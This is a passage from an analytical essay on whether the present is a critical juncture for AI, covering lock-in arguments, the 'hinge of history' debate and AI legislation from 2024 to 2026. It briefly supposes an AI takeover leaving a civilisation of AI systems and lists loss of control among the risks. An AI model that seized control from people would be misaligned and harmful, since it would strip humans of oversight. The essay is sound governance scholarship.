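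Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "lock-in" more loosely than "permanence". They call a feature of society locked in once people can rule out many of the long-run outcomes that were possible before, even if society keeps changing. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects.

The same tools could enforce treaties. Dafoe had asked how to hold the winner of an AI race to a promise to share its gains. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their police and military AI to obey a treaty, and verify this by inspecting each other's systems. That would take a far better understanding of how AI systems work inside than anyone has today.

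MacAskill also thinks that rulers may not need permanent control from the start. If they can secure their power for 10 years, they might use those years to secure 20 more, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, 35% of regimes would survive ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but only 4% would survive thirty, or about 10 billion years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, about 81% would never lose power. Past dictators rarely managed even the first few stages, but they were mortal and had to rely on other people.

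A period can have effects that last a billion years without being highly critical. A century with such a legacy has what Capoccia and Kelemen call a temporal leverage of ten million, compared with 144 for January 1933. But if the century raised the chance of the outcome only from 20% to 30%, their formula would give it a criticality of 0.73, slightly less than the 0.76 for the hypothetical fifty-year AI agency.

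### Do effects wash out?

Some people who care about the far future reject the claim that the result will last, because they think the effects of everything except human extinction eventually fade. MacAskill replies that many of them also want to prevent an AI takeover, even though a takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation of AI systems. If they think that civilisation would be worse than a human one, they accept that an event this century can have a lasting effect without leaving the world empty. He sees no strong reason to accept this for AI takeover and reject it for, say, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world.

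That is a good reply to anyone who holds both views, but a consistent sceptic could give up both. MacAskill's own estimate is fairly modest. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

### What could anyone have done about the Industrial Revolution?

A period can transform the world and still give the people living in it little lasting influence. Garfinkel (2018) makes this objection in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, using the example of the Industrial Revolution. Someone who saw it coming and wanted to improve life centuries later would have struggled to find anything useful to do. In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel supported expanding work on AI but thought that the classic arguments for it had received too little scrutiny.

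In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky a similar question. Karnofsky answered that people could have tried to spread ideas about individual rights in the country likely to industrialise first. Enlightenment thinkers such as John Locke did roughly that, and Britain's later power spread their ideas around the world. Patel objected that these thinkers didn't anticipate an industrial revolution, and that somebody who did might have had worse political ideas. Karnofsky agreed that Locke was doing work that seemed good at any time.

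Patel's point is serious for AI governance because the example shows that early ideas can last, but not that people can recognise a juncture and steer it. A stronger reply to Garfinkel is that the Industrial Revolution gave nobody the means to lock in an outcome, whereas AI might. But Karnofsky himself considers lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case.

### Why this century and not another?

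In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that the present is probably not the most influential time in history. He measures a period's influence by how much good people can expect to do if they spend resources then instead of investing them for later. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

His main argument is that the claim starts out extremely unlikely, because so many people may live in the future and only a few can be the most influential. If there were a million centuries, this one would start with odds of about one in a million. To reach a 20% chance, the evidence would have to be about 250,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. He also argues that people's ability to influence the future has grown over time and will probably keep growing. Both arguments give reason to doubt that the opening will close,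 since later people may have as much influence as anyone alive now, or more.

Karnofsky replies that this century is plainly not a random one. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a 2021 interview, he said that economic growth could hardly continue at its current rate for more than another 8,200 years. At 2% a year, the economy would by then be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, or more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. He told Patel that growth alone puts this century among the 80 or so most significant. Starting from a probability of one in 80 that this century is the most important, evidence need only be about 20 times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false to raise the probability to 20%.

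MacAskill seems sympathetic to the argument from growth, according to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a set of notes on his paper. But he takes it to show only that the most important time might fall somewhere in the next few thousand years. He adds that fast growth may reduce people's influence, because it makes planning harder. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to narrow 80 candidate centuries down to one. Lock-in would help if it happened soon, because later centuries would then have fewer influential people to compare with. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

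However, a critical juncture only has to stand out from the years around it, not from the whole of history. MacAskill's 2020 view that some later century will matter more is therefore compatible with his 2025 view that this century will settle about a third of what is still open.

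## 2024 to 2026: deadlines for action and what happened by them

A claim about eighteen months can be checked sooner than a claim about a whole century. In *The case for targeted regulation*, posted on 31 October 2024, the AI lab Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". That put the deadline at the end of April 2026.

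Anthropic's reason was the speed of progress. It cited scores on SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, which had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. A year earlier, the company had warned that advanced models might pose real risks within two to three years by helping with cyber-attacks or with biological and other weapons. It now thought those risks were much closer, and feared that governments that waited would pass hasty, badly designed laws.

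Anthropic asked for simple, narrow rules that would require companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that they are accurate. It also wanted regulation to push companies to make those policies good, since a company could otherwise publish a very weak one. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

### What was law by April 2026

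The European Union finalised its AI Act in 2024, before Anthropic set its eighteen-month deadline. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply within that period, in August 2025.

American states did more of what Anthropic had asked for. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes both as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He says Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, in early 2026, though that doesn't establish that the governor had signed it by April. Other state laws dealt with different problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Utah law that requires some chatbots to identify themselves as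 artificial.

The federal government instead moved away from regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had put few binding limits on developers, and the Trump administration rescinded it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that tried to stop states from regulating AI, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. In September 2026, more than four months after the deadline, Congress was still far from agreeing on any safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

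When the deadline passed, Anthropic's first choice had failed, but its backstop had partly worked because a few states had required transparency, one of the three things the company wanted.

### Stronger proposals after the deadline

Politicians have since proposed much more. On 23 July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 4 December there were three serious bills on the most capable models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

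- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

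Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after eighteen months. If the act became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, more than two years after Anthropic's deadline. Nagar and Eaves cite the research group METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks about six times longer by the end of the eighteen months.

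The White House has begun to act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. The administration has also given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can drop such arrangements as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

The British government hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to reach an international agreement on AI before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting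 and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Anthropic's change of mind

In June 2026 Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why legislation had been risky in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. He gave Anthropic's own safety policy as an example. If the company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, some that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's policy.

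This is an awkward explanation from a company that gave governments a deadline in 2024. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic mainly wanted transparency at the time, as Amodei now suggests. In that case, though, meeting the deadline would have given governments a better view of the risks but done little by itself to prevent them. Amodei concedes that such measures "are not enough".

He now wants AI rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, but they might burden smaller competitors more, so its support is only weak evidence that the rules are right.

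The essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came out two months after the window in the company's 2024 post should have closed. It ends with a section called "A window of opportunity", in which he argues that clear evidence of AI's risks, its first economic effects and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay. In Kingdon's account, a policy window opens when there is a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable public mood.

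### What would count as the window having closed?

Whether the window has closed depends on what it was for, which Anthropic never specified. If it was a chance to pass laws, it hasn't closed, because the bills of December 2026 are stronger than anything Congress had seriously considered before.

If the window was a chance to prevent harm before the danger arrived, it has closed for some risks but not for others. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that the danger to cybersecurity is already here, and that biological risks may soon follow. A law passed now would be too late to be "proactive" about cybersecurity, but perhaps not about biological risks. Anthropic's earlier forecast of two to three years was about right for cybersecurity.

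A deadline marks a critical juncture only if the same law would achieve much less if governments passed it later. Nobody has shown this for April 2026. It would be true if, in the meantime, developers had released a dangerous model that anyone could copy, since no later law could recall it, or if AI companies had become too powerful to regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. That fits the worry about companies' power, although the bills in Washington got stronger.

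Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei does argue that the effects could be lasting, though he doesn't mention junctures. He fears that fast growth could leave the economy stuck with extreme inequality, that a government with autonomous weapons could entrench itself, and that AI could make repression permanent. His remedies are mostly taxes, limits on weapons and surveillance, and export controls on chips. The three bills deal mainly with testing and approving models, so Congress is most active on the part of his programme where he gives the least reason to expect lasting effects.

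### Did the window open too early?

A month after Anthropic set its deadline, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that people worried about AI safety had already tried to do too much. In his account, a window opened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, before most of the serious harms existed, so campaigners had to ask for rules against things that AI could not yet do. Such rules are unpopular because they impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later. Vivid warnings about AI-designed pathogens also damaged the campaigners' credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

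Leicht thinks they should have used the first window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which test models for governments and attract far less opposition than regulation does. These institutes could then give trusted advice when the next window opened. Events have supported much of this. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, survived the change of president, and the SAFE AI Act would give it the power to limit the growth of capabilities. A second window also opened once the risks were easier to see. But Leicht accepts that this strategy depends on dangers growing gradually enough to give warning. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, there may be no useful second window.

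Bommasani and colleagues worry more about missing the first one. Governor Gavin Newsom requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Their main example is the internet. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, though researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that infected 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place. They conclude that the chance to secure the internet's foundations had passed by 2002.

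This is a good example of path dependence but a weaker example of lock-in. Engineers have since added encryption and other protections to the old design, so the early choices made security more expensive but not impossible. The report's tobacco example is closer to an ordinary policy window. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first American regulation, a mild warning on packets, didn't come until 1966, and the large legal settlement with the industry came in 1998. Governments got more chances to act, but many people died in the meantime. Weak federal rules also overrode stronger state efforts, which is a reason to care whether a federal AI law would do the same.

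Bommasani and colleagues warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", but say they are unsure whether the most extreme fears about AI are justified. They use "critical junctures" only for moments in their historical cases when regulation could have changed the outcome.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worries about acting both too late and too early. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the opportunity to shape AI is "rapidly narrowing". It cites estimates that the computing power used in training grows fourfold to fivefold each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined annual gain of 12 to 15 times. The AI Act took over three years to pass, long enough for a gain of more than 1,700 times at the lower rate.

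Yet CFG also fears that the Act was premature and could lock European institutions into rules that don't suit the AI that actually arrives. It proposes giving governments more technical expertise and making their rules easier to change. That would help with both problems, but it makes the closing window less important, because governments that can easily revise their rules don't need to get everything right before it closes.

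### Writers who use the idea of a juncture

Nagar and Eaves, who compared AI to the Black Death, are among the few who call it a critical juncture in the political scientists' sense. They found "little work" on how AI as a juncture might interact with existing institutions. They give four reasons to expect AI to push countries' institutions further apart:

1. AI affects many industries in different ways, and each country will adapt to suit the industries it depends on.
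2. AI changes faster than the law, so old legal differences affect how countries respond. One study found that American platforms removed deepfakes when people reported them as copyright infringement, but left them up when people reported them as violations of privacy. China had passed specific rules on deepfakes in 2022.
3. Access is very unequal. The United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not even online.
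4. Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees a way to industrialise and appointed an AI minister, while Britain worried about large-scale harm and set up an institute to test models.

The fourth reason is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree on what a shock is and still respond to it very differently. Nagar and Eaves contrast AI with COVID-19, which nearly every government recognised as an infectious disease. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that responses to COVID-19 ranged from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict quarantines in China.

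The four reasons explain why countries would diverge but not why they would stay apart, which is a larger gap. Serfdom lasted in Eastern Europe because lords had power over peasants and a reason to keep it, whereas a country without an AI ministry can set one up next year. Unequal access to chips is the most plausible source of lasting differences, because rich countries can use their lead to pay for the next generation of chips. Nagar and Eaves themselves expect much less divergence if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly.

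In August 2026, Jedlička used the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models and in how people use them. Developers choose what data to train a model on and what it should refuse to do, and they may carry these choices over to its successors. Some Chinese models, for example, refuse politically sensitive requests, probably because of China's rules on AI content.

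The Chinese example may not be an imprint. If the refusals continue because regulators still demand them, they result from current law rather than an early choice, and they could disappear soon after the law changes. A better test would be whether a model keeps a behavior after its developer no longer has a reason to want it.

Jedlička's argument relies on path dependence and does not require a critical juncture. One of his examples even shows a shock undoing earlier choices. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths. The Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard, although each railway had already paid for its own tracks.

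### Crises can reopen the question

A missed deadline matters less if a shock can later undo old arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China each put national advantage first. They expect a crisis to create the next opening. The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules on bank capital.

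Not every crisis leads to lasting international change. The WannaCry cyber-attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber-attacks, but very little changed internationally. COVID-19 and its effects killed at least 19 million people by one estimate of excess deaths, but the pandemic led to few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

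Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and somebody has the authority to act quickly. These conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. An AI crisis might well not meet the first two, since a cyber-attack could hurt one country and help another, and governments could argue for months about whether an AI system caused it.

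They recommend preparing draft treaties and agreed "red lines" in advance, because the window for action after a crisis closes as attention moves on. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks April 2026 was the last chance. But it also makes the years before a crisis more important, since the institutions and drafts that exist when it starts will limit what governments can do. The argument also assumes that the world can recover from the crisis that opens the window.

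### Preparing without committing

In Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI suggest a way around the choice between acting early and waiting. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

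1. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such large effects on national security will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

The measures Winter and Bullock have in mind include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new law.

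In the earlier invented example, waiting cut a government's chance of affecting the outcome from 50% to 20%. The aim is to keep that chance high while the government learns. If preparation raised the later figure to 40%, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.30 for acting at once, so waiting would be better even if mistakes did no harm.

This approach changes the deadline without removing it. If capacity takes five years to build and transformative AI is four years away, governments are already late. Preparation also involves some commitments, such as an agency's first staff and powers. And at some point governments have to use the option. Amodei describes Anthropic's earlier policy as preserving "optionality", and by June 2026 he thought the time for that had passed. Winter and Bullock may not disagree, but governments following their advice would need a way to tell when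 to use the option.

### Who is in the room

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, ask which governments will settle the rules, while most of these writers ask whether governments will do so in time. Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. If the rules made now are hard to reverse, African countries could spend decades under rules they had little part in writing. Safety tests designed elsewhere already work less reliably in African settings, where infrastructure and languages differ.

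The two researchers also read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. They rated all thirteen countries' strategies high for their emphasis on development, but rated only two high for safety and six low. When governments discussed risks, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy and bias, and said little about the concentration of power. These ratings are two people's judgements of what governments say, so they are better evidence of priorities than of practice. They also don't test whether the rules will last, which Iluobe and Selvan largely assume.

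If they are right about that, hurrying to settle the rules by a deadline favours the countries that already have experts, companies and seats in the negotiations. Waiting for a crisis may not help the others either. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over the new financial rules after the 2008 crisis, even though it had hurt them too. The Manchester Compact could be slightly more inclusive, because South Africa and the African Union both belong to the G20, but most African governments would have to rely on the Union to represent them.
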